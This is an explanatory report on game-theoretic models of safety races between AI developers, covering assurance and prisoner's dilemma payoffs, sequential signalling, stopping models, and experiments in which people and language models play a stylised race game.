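# Sequential signalling and assurance between AI developers under uncertainty about commitment to safety

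## The assurance game and why AI developers may be playing it

In an assurance game, two parties both do best by cooperating, but each wants to cooperate only if it expects the other to. The game is also called the stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who doubts his partner goes after the hare. Political scientists have long used the game to study arms races. It may also describe the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, if each would rather take its time over safety but fears being the only one to do so. When one company acts before another, its actions can also serve as a signal, which the second company uses to infer what the first wants and will do next.

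The heads of two such companies spoke in these terms at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he said. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter. He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world agreed to at least some minimum standards. On a panel that same week with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good, though it would take coordination. Amodei, who expects AI to overtake people sooner than Hassabis does, said he preferred Hassabis's timeline and wished he had five to ten years.

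The moderator pointed out that Amodei could just slow down. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work it out. So he doubted that an agreement could be reached with rival states, not with Google DeepMind. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an economic model of the same problem, conflates the two Davos occasions and attributes the words "I would prefer that" to Amodei, but the Forum's transcript and Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) both attribute them to Hassabis.

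### A table of payoffs

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between being careful (testing, delaying, pausing) and racing. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's, combining profit, reputation and the developer's own share of the harm from any disaster. The payoffs are invented, and all numbers derived from them are this report's own calculations.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
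| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual care is an equilibrium because A gets 4 from care and 3 from racing when B is careful, and the same holds for B. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a developer that turned careful against a racing rival would fall from 2 to 0. Neither mixed cell is an equilibrium, because each developer would gain by switching to match the other. Both developers prefer mutual care, which gives each of them 4, to mutual racing, which gives each of them 2, but neither can move them both from racing to care by itself.

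A developer with these payoffs is a committed type, meaning that it prefers to be careful if its rival is careful. Against a careful rival, it gets 4 from being careful and 3 from racing. The term "committed" does not imply that the developer has made a promise or is especially virtuous.

### How sure a careful developer has to be

Now let the two choose simultaneously, so that neither sees the other's decision before making its own. A has to act on a belief, which in game theory is just a probability. Call p the probability that A gives to B being careful. Care then pays A 4p on average, since it gets 4 if B is careful and nothing if B races. Racing pays 3p + 2(1−p). Care is at least as good when

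4p ≥ 3p + 2(1−p),

which simplifies to 3p ≥ 2, or p ≥ 2/3.

A committed type that is 60% sure of its rival therefore races: care is worth 2.4 to it and racing 2.6. If B is also a committed type, and also 60% sure, B races too. They end with 2 each when they could have had 4, and neither of them wanted the race. Fear was enough. (At exactly 2/3 a developer is indifferent, which gives the game a third equilibrium, where each is careful two times in three. It is a precarious one, since any small gain or loss of confidence tips a developer fully towards care or racing.)

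*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) gives the same threshold in general form as w/(w+b). Here w is what a developer loses by being careful against a racer, and b is what it loses by racing against a careful rival. In the table these are 2 and 1. Commitment therefore comes in degrees. If the payoff from racing against a careful rival were 3.9, the developer would still count as committed, but it would need to be about 95% sure that its rival would be careful before being careful itself. If that payoff were only 1, it would need to be only 40% sure (this report's calculations).

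### The prisoner's dilemma, one number away

Change the 3 to a 5 and the game becomes the prisoner's dilemma.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing now gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, 5 rather than 4 if B is careful and 2 rather than 0 if B races. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, though both developers would still prefer mutual care. A developer with these payoffs is the racing type. Reassurance doesn't change its choice, because it would still race if it were certain that its rival would be careful.

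A company's payoff in that cell is the 4 it would get from mutual care, plus the value of getting ahead, minus its own share of the extra expected harm. If the lead is worth 3, a company that bears 4 of the harm gets 3 and is a committed type, while one that bears only 2 and leaves the rest to the public gets 5 and is a racing type (author's arithmetic). The danger to the world can be the same in both cases. The payoff is higher if the lead lasts and wins customers permanently, or if the company's legal form limits the owners' losses to what the company is worth. It is lower if a disaster would kill the owners along with everyone else.

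The Davos remarks do not settle which table applies, because companies in both tables, including racing types, prefer everyone slowing down (a payoff of 4) to everyone racing (2). The two games differ in what a company would do if its rivals had already stopped. Chang's question to Hassabis came close to asking this, but Hassabis risked nothing by his answer, and Wright remarks that it was easy to give when nobody expects all the other companies to agree. Seeing companies race does not settle the question either, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in both tables.

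### The case for each reading

People who see a prisoner's dilemma usually start with the size of the prize. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a lag of months on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most of the thinking that people do) could become permanent, and that any arms-control agreement would therefore be unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy and too tempting. Hunter Ash makes a related point about deterrence. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but on the view of those who fear AGI, building it is the same act as firing it, and a side that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

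*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper for the American policy research organisation RAND, turns this reading into a model. Two identical countries choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less weight to reducing risk. Exactly one of them gets AGI, and both hold the same view of its benefits and dangers. If the advantage of getting there first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying, the countries are more likely to accelerate. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that countries can steer their own firms, so its results apply to companies only by analogy. The paper describes a trap in which neither side can change course alone without losing, though both would gain by changing together. That description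 also fits mutual racing in the assurance game exactly.

Commercial and political pressures also make a lead more valuable, which gives companies more reason to race. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* (2026) lists domestic and global competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to a slowdown. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have been heading towards possibly record-breaking stock market listings, though OpenAI has postponed its listing beyond this year.

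*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner and Ash to dispute them. In its model, both sides get 0 if neither builds a superintelligent AI. Winning the race with an AI under control is worth W, and losing to such an AI is worth −W. If both sides build, each has an even chance of winning. But with probability q, the winner loses control of its AI and everyone suffers a loss D. A side that builds while the other holds back therefore expects (1−q)W − qD, which is less than the 0 it would get from mutual restraint whenever q is greater than W/(W+D) (author's arithmetic from the essay's assumptions). In the essay's own example, catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, so the threshold is 10%. The threshold is Ash's 50% only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good.

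Above the crossover the game is a stag hunt, and an agreement does not strictly need enforcing, because each side keeps to it out of self-interest once it is sure the other will too. The hard part is becoming sure. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium. If its rival builds, a developer that holds back faces the same risk of catastrophe and is certain to lose if catastrophe does not come, so building is the best reply to building whenever q is below 1.

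How much this proves about real companies depends on the ratio of D to W, which nobody has measured. The essay cites as encouraging that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, though Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". A reader commented on the essay that building the technology quickly might determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less for ever, which would make W very large. The argument establishes that an assurance game is possible at risk levels some of these leaders say they accept, but it cannot show that they weigh the outcomes in the way it requires.

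Fudenberg and Koh give a reason to expect both readings to be right at different times. In their model, each firm's profits grow with its own technology, but developing the technology carries a continuing risk of a disaster that permanently wipes out all profits. A firm compares the percentage by which further development raises its profits with the chance of disaster over the same period. To illustrate with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose another year of work would raise profits by 20%. If the yearly risk of disaster is 10%, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is 30%, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too. If risk rises as systems grow more capable, while each further advance adds proportionally less to profits, the same two companies can begin as racing types and become committed ones even though their preferences haven't changed.

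*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September 2026. On that account, their statements might reflect a real change in payoffs, or they might be more of what Wright complained of. AP observes that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, and that their proposals depend on one another's collaboration and, to an extent, on government. A committed type would set that condition, but so would a racing type that did not expect anyone to meet it.

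### Different developers, different payoffs

Using a single payoff table for both developers is convenient, but there are good reasons to doubt that it fits both. Suppose the leader in the essay's model wins three races in four, catastrophe remains nine times as bad as winning is good, and the chance of catastrophe is 3%. The leader then prefers mutual racing even to mutual restraint, because it expects to win, while the laggard is in a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance rises to 20%, both are in an assurance game (author's arithmetic). The companies also disagree about the chance of catastrophe. If the crossover is at 10%, a company that puts the chance at 5% is a racing type and one that puts it at 20% is a committed type, even if they care about the same things.

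There are also more than two developers. Suppose a company has three rivals who choose independently, and any one of them racing does as much damage as all three. To be 2/3 sure that all three will be careful, the company has to be about 87% sure of each (author's arithmetic). Hassabis set a stricter condition when he said that a pause is no use unless the whole world agrees.

Acharya and Ramsay show that doubt about which game is being played can do more harm than either game's payoffs suggest. Suppose low values on a scale mean a prisoner's dilemma and high values an assurance game, and each side reads the scale, at least one of them with a small error. A side races if its reading is so low that it is certain of the prisoner's dilemma. A side whose reading is just above that point thinks the other's reading is as likely to be below its own as above. It can therefore be at most about 50%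 sure that the other will take care, which is less than the 2/3 it needs, so it races too. The same reasoning applies to each higher reading in turn. In the only equilibrium, everyone races, even when both sides are certain that they are in an assurance game and certain that the other is certain too.

With errors of this kind, the result holds only if the threshold is above one half, as it is in the shared example, and if some readings make a side certain that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Companies surely do not follow chains of guesses about guesses to the end, and Acharya and Ramsay offer the chain as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions of one another. Still, they find that talk does not repair the damage when only one side speaks and chooses from a finite set of messages. They contrast this with Baliga and Sjöström (2004), where the uncertainty is about each side's private costs and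 talk can make cooperation more likely.

### Types, beliefs and signals

A player's type is its preferences, as represented by its payoffs. Each player knows its own type but is uncertain about its rival's. Besides the committed type and the racing type, there may be an always-careful type, which is careful whatever its rival does. Trust is the probability a developer assigns to its rival being a committed type.

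A committed rival may still race out of fear, so if all developers are either committed or racing types, p can be lower than trust but never higher. Trust of at least 2/3 is therefore necessary for care when the two developers choose simultaneously. Even complete trust does not guarantee care, because two committed types that each expect the other to race will both race.

A developer's behaviour can change a rival's beliefs about its type only if different types behave differently. If committed types delay a risky release and racing types do not, their behaviour is separating, and a rival that sees the delay learns which type it faces. If both types delay, their behaviour is pooling, and the rival learns nothing about the developer's type. Racing types have a motive to pool. Persuading a rival to be careful raises a committed type's payoff from 2 to 4 and a racing type's from 2 to 5, so racing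 types gain more from being trusted. A rival therefore cannot identify a committed type from friendly remarks at a conference, because either type can make them.

Letting one developer choose before the other offers a way out, but the terms used to describe this carry assumptions. "First" means that one developer settles its conduct before the other chooses, and that both know the order. It does not imply that the first mover has better technology. (Abraham and colleagues use "first mover" differently, for the country that gets AGI first.) "Observe" implies that the second mover sees that conduct promptly, correctly and in full, though much of a company's safety work is done in private. "Commit", as a verb, implies that the first mover cannot reverse its choice once the second has acted. A committed type need not be able to bind itself in this way, since it may sincerely prefer mutual care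 and still be free to end its pause the following week.

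## When the second developer sees the first one's choice

### Solving the game backwards

Suppose A chooses first, B sees A's choice before making its own, and neither can reverse its choice. Both are committed types, and both know it. Game theorists solve a game like this backwards, working out the last decision before the first.

If A has been careful, B gets 4 by being careful and 3 by racing, so B is careful. If A has raced, B gets nothing by being careful and 2 by racing, so B races. A can work out before it moves that B will copy it, so A is choosing between 4 and 2. A is therefore careful, B follows, and each gets 4.

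When the two chose simultaneously, A had to be at least 2/3 sure that B would be careful, and B's care depended on what B expected of A. When A goes first, B sees A's choice, so B's decision no longer depends on a guess about A. A still has to know B's payoffs and be confident that B will act on them.

Mutual racing is an equilibrium only in a weak sense. Suppose B plans to race whatever A does. If A is sure of this, racing is A's best reply, and neither gains by changing its plan alone. But if A were careful anyway, B would lose 1 by sticking to its plan. Subgame perfection, the usual standard for games played in sequence, requires each player's plan to be its best choice from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. By that standard, the only equilibrium outcome is that A is careful and B is then careful too.

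If B is a racing type, it gets 5 from racing and 4 from care when A is careful, so it races and A gets nothing. If A races, B races too, and each gets 2. A therefore races, although it is a committed type and would have been careful with a different rival. B would do better if it could bind itself to copy A, because A would then be careful and B would get 4 instead of 2.

The first mover's type matters much less. Let A be the racing type and B the committed one. A would like to get 5 by racing against a careful rival, but B will see A racing and race too. A is therefore again choosing between 4 for care and 2 for racing, so it chooses care. This holds only if A's choice is final. If A could switch once B had settled on care, a racing type would switch to get 5, while a committed type would stay careful, because it would get only 3 by switching instead of 4.

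The argument extends to any number of developers moving in turn. Suppose a careful developer gets 4 if everyone is careful and nothing if anyone races. A developer committed to safety that races anyway gets 3 if all the others are careful and 2 if any of them race. If the last mover is committed and has seen only care, it is careful too. The developer before it compares 4 from care with 2 from racing, because the last mover would race in response. The same comparison holds all the way back to the first mover. When four such developers chose simultaneously, each had to be about 87% sure of every rival. In sequence, they need only know each other's payoffs and see each other's choices. Even a racing type in the middle of the sequence does no harm, because the developers after it would respond to its racing by racing themselves, leaving it with 2. A racing type in last place makes everyone race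 (author's arithmetic).

Fudenberg and Koh make the same extension to any number of firms, and cite Gale's 1995 work on a similar game of irreversible investment. The more developers there are, the more the first mover has to assume. It has to be sure that every later developer will see the earlier choices, has the payoffs it appears to have, and is equally sure of the developers after it.

### When each developer picks its own moment

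In *Racing to Ruin*, two AI firms each choose when to stop developing. Neither is assigned to go first, so each can wait for the other. Fudenberg and Koh treat a stop as final, reasoning that a firm that has broken up its teams and infrastructure could not easily start again. They first assume that each firm sees the other's stop immediately, and later relax this assumption. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from the technology it has, but earns less as its rival pulls ahead. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced of the two firms' technologies and disappears only when both firms have stopped.

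A firm's impatience does not affect how it compares the growth in its profits with the risk of disaster, because both apply to its whole stream of future profits.

That comparison gives two limits on how far the technology goes. The lower limit, which Fudenberg and Koh call the monopolist's stopping point, is where a firm would stop if its rival never moved beyond the starting level. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had stopped at the same level. They assume that more work raises a firm's profits by at least as large a percentage when its rival is close as when its rival is far behind, so the upper limit is never below the lower limit.

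At the upper limit, the two firms become committed types, and a firm that saw its rival stop alongside it would stop too. Below that limit, it would continue for a while and take the lead.

No equilibrium goes past the ceiling, by the same argument as for A and B. If one firm has stopped at or before the ceiling, the other stops as soon as it reaches the ceiling, because more work is no longer worth the risk. Now suppose that both firms reach the ceiling still developing, and that one of them is due to carry on. If it stops instead, its rival sees this and, now developing alone, stops too. That leaves the firms level, with no further risk. The first firm would do worse by carrying on, even if its rival stayed at the ceiling, which is the best it could hope for.

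The race also cannot end below the floor, because the last firm to stop has at least as much to gain from more work as a firm whose rival never started. And the firms cannot stop together below the ceiling, because each would do better to let the other stop and then continue alone for a while.

In the remaining outcomes, either both firms stop together at the ceiling or they stop at different times, both below it. When they stop at different times, the first to stop does worse than the second, but stopping early may still be worthwhile if it gets the rival to stop soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh show that stopping together at the ceiling is an equilibrium if it is at least as good for a firm as stopping first at any earlier time. If it is strictly better, it is the only equilibrium. A firm would then have reason to stop early only if it feared that its rival would stop first at a later, less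 convenient time. That later stop would need a still later one to justify it, and no stop in this chain makes sense by itself.

### A contest in numbers

One of their examples is a contest for market share. A firm's profit is its market share times a prize that grows at rate β with the firm's technology. A higher γ means a given lead wins more of the market. The rate of disaster starts at λ0 and grows at rate κ as the technology advances. Here β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ0 = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, and technology is measured by the time a firm has spent developing.

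When the firms are level, a little more work raises a firm's profits at the rate β + γ/2, which is 0.8. The ceiling is where the rate of disaster reaches the same value:

0.2 × e^(0.4t) = 0.8, so t = (1/0.4) × ln 4 ≈ 3.5.

Against a rival that has not yet started, the gain is β + γ/(e^(γt) + 1). It falls as the lead grows, because less of the market is left to take. It equals the rate of disaster, about 0.43, at about t = 1.9, which is the floor. With these values, the two firms stop together at the ceiling.

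The chance of a disaster before the firms reach the ceiling is about 78%. If they could agree on a common stopping point, neither would count the share it hoped to take from the other, and only the 0.3 would be left to weigh against the risk. They would stop at about t = 1.0, with a 22% chance of disaster by then. With an initial profit of 1 a year and a discount rate of 10%, each firm's prospects at the start are worth 10 if neither ever develops anything further, 10.5 if both stop at the agreed point, and 7.3 if both go to the ceiling (author's arithmetic from the paper's formulas). Going to the ceiling therefore leaves both firms worse off than not developing further, even though they can see each other perfectly and have no doubts about each other.

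A firm that tried to prevent this by stopping at the beginning would get about 2.1. Its rival would see the stop, carry on to 1.9 and take 87% of the market (author's arithmetic). The rival is still a racing type at that stage, so seeing A take care does not lead it to do the same. A visible first move secures care only once care has become the rival's best reply, which may be much later than either firm would have chosen.

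The parameter values are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for AI. The direction of the effects holds more generally. If γ is zero, so that the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, the floor, the ceiling and the best common stopping point all equal about 1.0. The ceiling rises with γ, and a higher risk of disaster lowers both the floor and the ceiling. When γ is above about 1.8, in the equilibrium where one firm is assigned to stop first, that firm stops early and its rival continues for a time before stopping too. A rival that keeps developing for a while after seeing another firm stop may therefore still be responding to the stop.

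### When a pause can end

Companies can usually restart what they have paused. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let each firm set its speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and change it whenever it likes. A safety threshold, standing for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold there is no danger. Above it, disaster becomes more likely the greater the distance, and a pause does not remove the danger until safety has caught up. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is the larger. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the contest.)

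They focus on strategies that depend only on the current positions of the two firms and the threshold. The racing strategy is to go at full speed in every situation.

Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level race while they are below the threshold. Once they reach it, they advance with safety at speed g. If they are somewhat above it, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are far above it, they race because waiting is no longer worth it. A firm that is behind races until it draws level. The firm in front chooses its best response, which may be to pause at once, race a little further before pausing, or never wait if safety is far behind.

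Which of these can be an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual, changing risk.

| Effective hazard | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1−g)(α−β) | an equilibrium | cannot last |
| Between the two cutoffs | an equilibrium | an equilibrium |
| Above (1−g)α | not an equilibrium | an equilibrium |

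If both firms speed up from g to full speed, each gains α per unit of its own extra speed and loses β per unit of its rival's, so its profits grow faster by (1−g)(α−β). This is the lower cutoff. When the hazard is below it, both firms would rather race together than pace together, so they have nothing to coordinate on. (The public may see it differently, because the firms count only their own profits.) The upper cutoff is (1−g)α, the larger amount a firm gives up by slowing down alone, when its rival does not slow down in return. Above this cutoff, a firm in front gains by slowing for a while, even against a rival that never will. Between the cutoffs, the firms play an assurance game. The width of this region is (1−g)β, so it is wider the more each firm's progress harms the other, and it would vanish if there were no such harm.

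Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9. The hazard lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. If we rescale time so that firms discount the future at 10% a year, the hazard is 3% a year and the cutoffs are about 1.7% and 3.3%. Two firms that are level at the threshold each get 0.4 per unit of initial profit if they pace forever and 0.345 if they race forever (author's arithmetic).

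Suppose one firm has a small lead and slows down first. The firm behind keeps racing and soon catches up. If both then pace, the leader's payoff from slowing down is 0.370. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to return to racing too. It has then given up its lead for a short spell of safety, and its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. (The 0.370 is the author's calculation; the other two figures are Fudenberg and Koh's.) The leader should therefore slow down if it expects the rival to pace after catching up, and race if it expects the rival to keep racing, but it cannot tell from its own payoffs which to expect.

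Backward induction no longer helps when the leader can reverse its slowdown, because there is no last move to reason back from. When a stop was final, the rival could take it as given, and at the ceiling its best reply was to stop too. If the leader can speed up again at any time, the rival has to predict what the leader will do once they are level. The leader's choice depends in turn on what it expects from the rival, which is the circular reasoning that moving first was supposed to prevent.

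The leader also learns nothing about its rival's strategy by watching it catch up. A follower races until it draws level under both the pacing and racing strategies, so a rival that keeps racing after the announcement of a slowdown may or may not be about to cooperate. The leader can learn from the rival's conduct only after the rival has drawn level.

Memory helps sustain pacing but does not cause it. If the hazard never exceeds (1−g)α, two firms that start level on the threshold can pace for ever if and only if each prefers this to racing for ever. Each firm sustains pacing by threatening to race permanently after any departure from it. The threat is credible because racing is a best reply to racing, which is also why two firms that are already racing can continue. The threat also depends on each firm seeing the other's true capabilities, so a delay before internal systems become visible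 weakens it.

Faster safety progress, a greater hazard and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain, but waiting makes it harder to begin. On the rescaled numbers, if the hazard above the threshold is a constant 3% a year, firms that are level with each other and have overshot the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up in less than about 3.7 years. If catching up would take longer, they race, even though they could have paced together had they started sooner (author's arithmetic).

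### How people played an AI race

These results all assume that players reason correctly about each other, which people may not do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. They paired participants as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe, which advanced them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared it.

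A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback at the end and lose everything they had earned from the race. The chance of this was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player who finished behind faced no such risk, however often they had chosen Unsafe. In the models above, by contrast, a disaster harms both firms.

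In a single round, Unsafe is always better and even mutual Unsafe beats mutual Safe. Over a whole race the payoffs are different. If players could only be Safe throughout or Unsafe throughout, their average earnings would be:

| Cap on risk | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
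| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

The rows for 60% and 90% are assurance games. At 60%, a player has to be about 68% sure of a Safe rival before choosing Safe, which is close to the 2/3 in the shared example. At 90%, being 3% sure is enough (author's arithmetic from the paper's formulas). Yet from the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time under both caps, compared with 64% under the 10% cap. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that people would be safer under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and it failed. Their prediction that people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would explain their choices also failed.

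The table leaves out strategies that respond to the rival, and the game no longer resembles an assurance game once they are included. A player who makes one early Unsafe move and then plays Safe beats an always-Safe rival by half a step, at very little risk. The only equilibria at 60% then begin with Unsafe. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to begin Safe and then copy the rival, partly because a player half a step behind can never suffer the setback.

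The rival's last move did predict people's choices. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one, enough to turn an even chance into about 70% (author's arithmetic from the reported coefficient). Backward induction relies on roughly this kind of copying by the second mover. But people were far from consistent in copying Safe moves, and some of the association may exist because some pairs were more reckless than others. In an analysis that allowed for each pair's general level of Unsafe play, the coefficient on the rival's last move, for a player who had just chosen Safe, fell from 0.64 to 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

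The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead and about a third higher for each step behind (author's arithmetic). This association was just significant (p = 0.048) in an analysis that accounted for the player's first-round choice, and not significant (p = 0.11) in one that did not. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The effect of a player's position is also hard to separate from the player's inclination to choose Unsafe, because choosing Unsafe is how a player gets ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han describe all the results on rivals' moves and race position as exploratory, and warn against reading them as the causal effect of one round on the next.

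A more basic limit of the experiment is that both players chose at the same time in every round and saw each other's choice only afterwards. A player who answered the rival's Safe move from the last round with another Safe move still had to guess the rival's current choice. Neither player could move first knowing that the rival would see the move before choosing, so the experiment cannot show whether a first mover would have relied on being copied. A direct test of sequential play would pick one player at random to move first and show that choice to the other player before they chose.

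### How language models played it

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same race against copies of themselves, with the same three caps on risk. Players again moved simultaneously in each round, without seeing each other's moves. Each model played as 60 players in two-player races, and two of the models also played in races with three to five players.

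Of the models, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe least often over the first five rounds (17% of the time) and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite most often (83%). Claude Sonnet 5 played it 22% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and people 56%. The models also reacted very differently to the cap. Gemini-3-Flash chose Unsafe every time when the cap was 10% and 54% of the time when it was 90%, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12% and 15% whatever the cap was.

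Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each group of players to predict the next choice from five facts about the race, then measured how much each fact contributed to the predictions. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the total for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. The share for Claude Opus 5 was 43%, which they attributed to the set-up. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always under the lowest cap and almost never under the highest, and so did the copy it was playing, so the rival's last move merely indicated which cap was in force.

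Falling behind had no consistent effect either. In the larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87% regardless of position. When the prompt described GPT-5-nano's company as run by someone with a strong appetite for risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect a selection effect, since the players that chose Unsafe most often had taken the lead.

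These descriptions had a far larger effect than anything that happened in the race. Across the models tested this way, changing the description from the most cautious to the least cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A model's response to a rival's careful move may therefore depend mostly on the description it is given of its role.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but could reconstruct the current state of the race only 37% of the time and work out an expected payoff only 17% of the time. A player that loses track of who is ahead cannot be responding to its position as the theory describes, even if its moves look the same.

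## When the first developer does not know whether its rival will follow

The argument for going first assumed that A knew B's payoffs. In practice A would have only an estimate. Let B be a committed type with probability q and a racing type otherwise. As before, B sees A's choice before making its own, and neither can reverse its choice.

If A is careful, a committed B is careful too and A gets 4, while a racing B races and A gets nothing. Care is therefore worth 4q to A on average. If A races, both types of B race, and A gets 2 for certain. Care is at least as good when

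4q ≥ 2,

which means q ≥ 1/2. When the two chose simultaneously, A needed trust of at least 2/3, and it also had to believe that a committed B would not race out of fear. A developer that is 60% sure of its rival races in the simultaneous game and is careful if it goes first. It still takes a real risk, because two times in five it ends up with nothing.

### Where the lower threshold comes from

Going first does not make care any more valuable. It makes racing less valuable.

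| | Care pays A | Racing pays A | Trust A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, if a committed B is careful | 4q | 2 + q | 2/3 |
| A first, B sees the choice | 4q | 2 | 1/2 |

In the simultaneous game, A might race while B is careful, which gives A a payoff of 3. This can't happen once B can see A racing, so the 3 no longer matters. Raising it to 3.9 therefore leaves the threshold for going first at 50%, though it pushed the simultaneous threshold up to about 95%. If racing against a careful rival gave A only 1, perhaps because a lone racer would take all the blame for an accident, going first would require more trust than the simultaneous game, 50% rather than 40% (author's arithmetic). Moving in turn lowers the threshold only if a developer gains more by racing alone than by racing alongside its rival.

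B's position changes even more, because a committed B that can see A's choice does not need to trust A. Suppose A is 60% sure of B, while B is only 30% sure of A. If they choose simultaneously, both race. If B goes first, care is worth 1.2 to B and racing is worth 2, so B races. If A goes first, care is worth 2.4 to A, so A is careful and a committed B follows, even though B still thinks A is probably a racing type. The developer with the worse reputation should therefore go first (author's arithmetic).

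When four developers move in turn, only the last one's type matters. Each of the first three compares 4q with 2, so 50% trust in the last developer is enough, provided the first three know that they all share it, whereas simultaneous choice required 87% trust in every rival (author's arithmetic).

Seeing the first choice also shortens the chain of guesses about each other's guesses that, in Acharya and Ramsay's account, can lead two sides to race although both are certain that they are in an assurance game. A second mover that sees the first being careful needs only its own reading of the situation. In their simplest example, a side whose reading lies more than twice the maximum error above the boundary with the prisoner's dilemma is certain that the other side is also certain of the assurance game. If that side went first, it could be careful and count on the other to copy it, so doubt would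 remain only near the boundary. Acharya and Ramsay do not analyse sequential moves, but this follows from their assumptions.

### Why the first mover's type drops out

A racing-type A cannot get its payoff of 5, because no rival that sees it race will be careful. Its expected payoff is therefore 4q from being careful and 2 from racing, the same as for a committed type. Both types of first mover are careful when q is above 1/2 and race when q is below 1/2.

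Games with hidden types are usually analysed using perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply given its beliefs and players update those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. When q is above 1/2, both types of A choose care (they pool), so seeing care does not change B's estimate of A's type. Bayes' rule does not determine B's belief if A races, because neither type is expected to race. In many signalling games, different beliefs after an unexpected move can support different equilibria. Here B's payoff depends only on what the two developers do, so its beliefs about A's preferences do not affect its choice.

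The two types of A may behave differently if B might be an always-careful type, because A could then race and B would still be careful. If 20% of second movers are always-careful, a committed A is careful when q is at least 35%, and a racing A is careful when q is at least 45%. When q is between those values, A's choice reveals its type (author's arithmetic). But this information doesn't help B, because A has no further decisions to make.

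A's type matters to B only if A's choice is not final or B cannot see it clearly. Suppose A can revise its choice once, after seeing B's. If B is careful, only a racing type of A would exploit it, leaving B with a payoff of 0. If B races, either type of A races and both developers get 2. Being careful is therefore worthwhile for B only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that A is not the racing type (author's arithmetic). A does not need to trust B, because it can switch to racing if B does, so B is effectively the first mover. B learns nothing from A's opening move, because either type could make it and lose nothing. To win B's trust, A would have to do something that a racing type would not copy.

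### The sequential security dilemma

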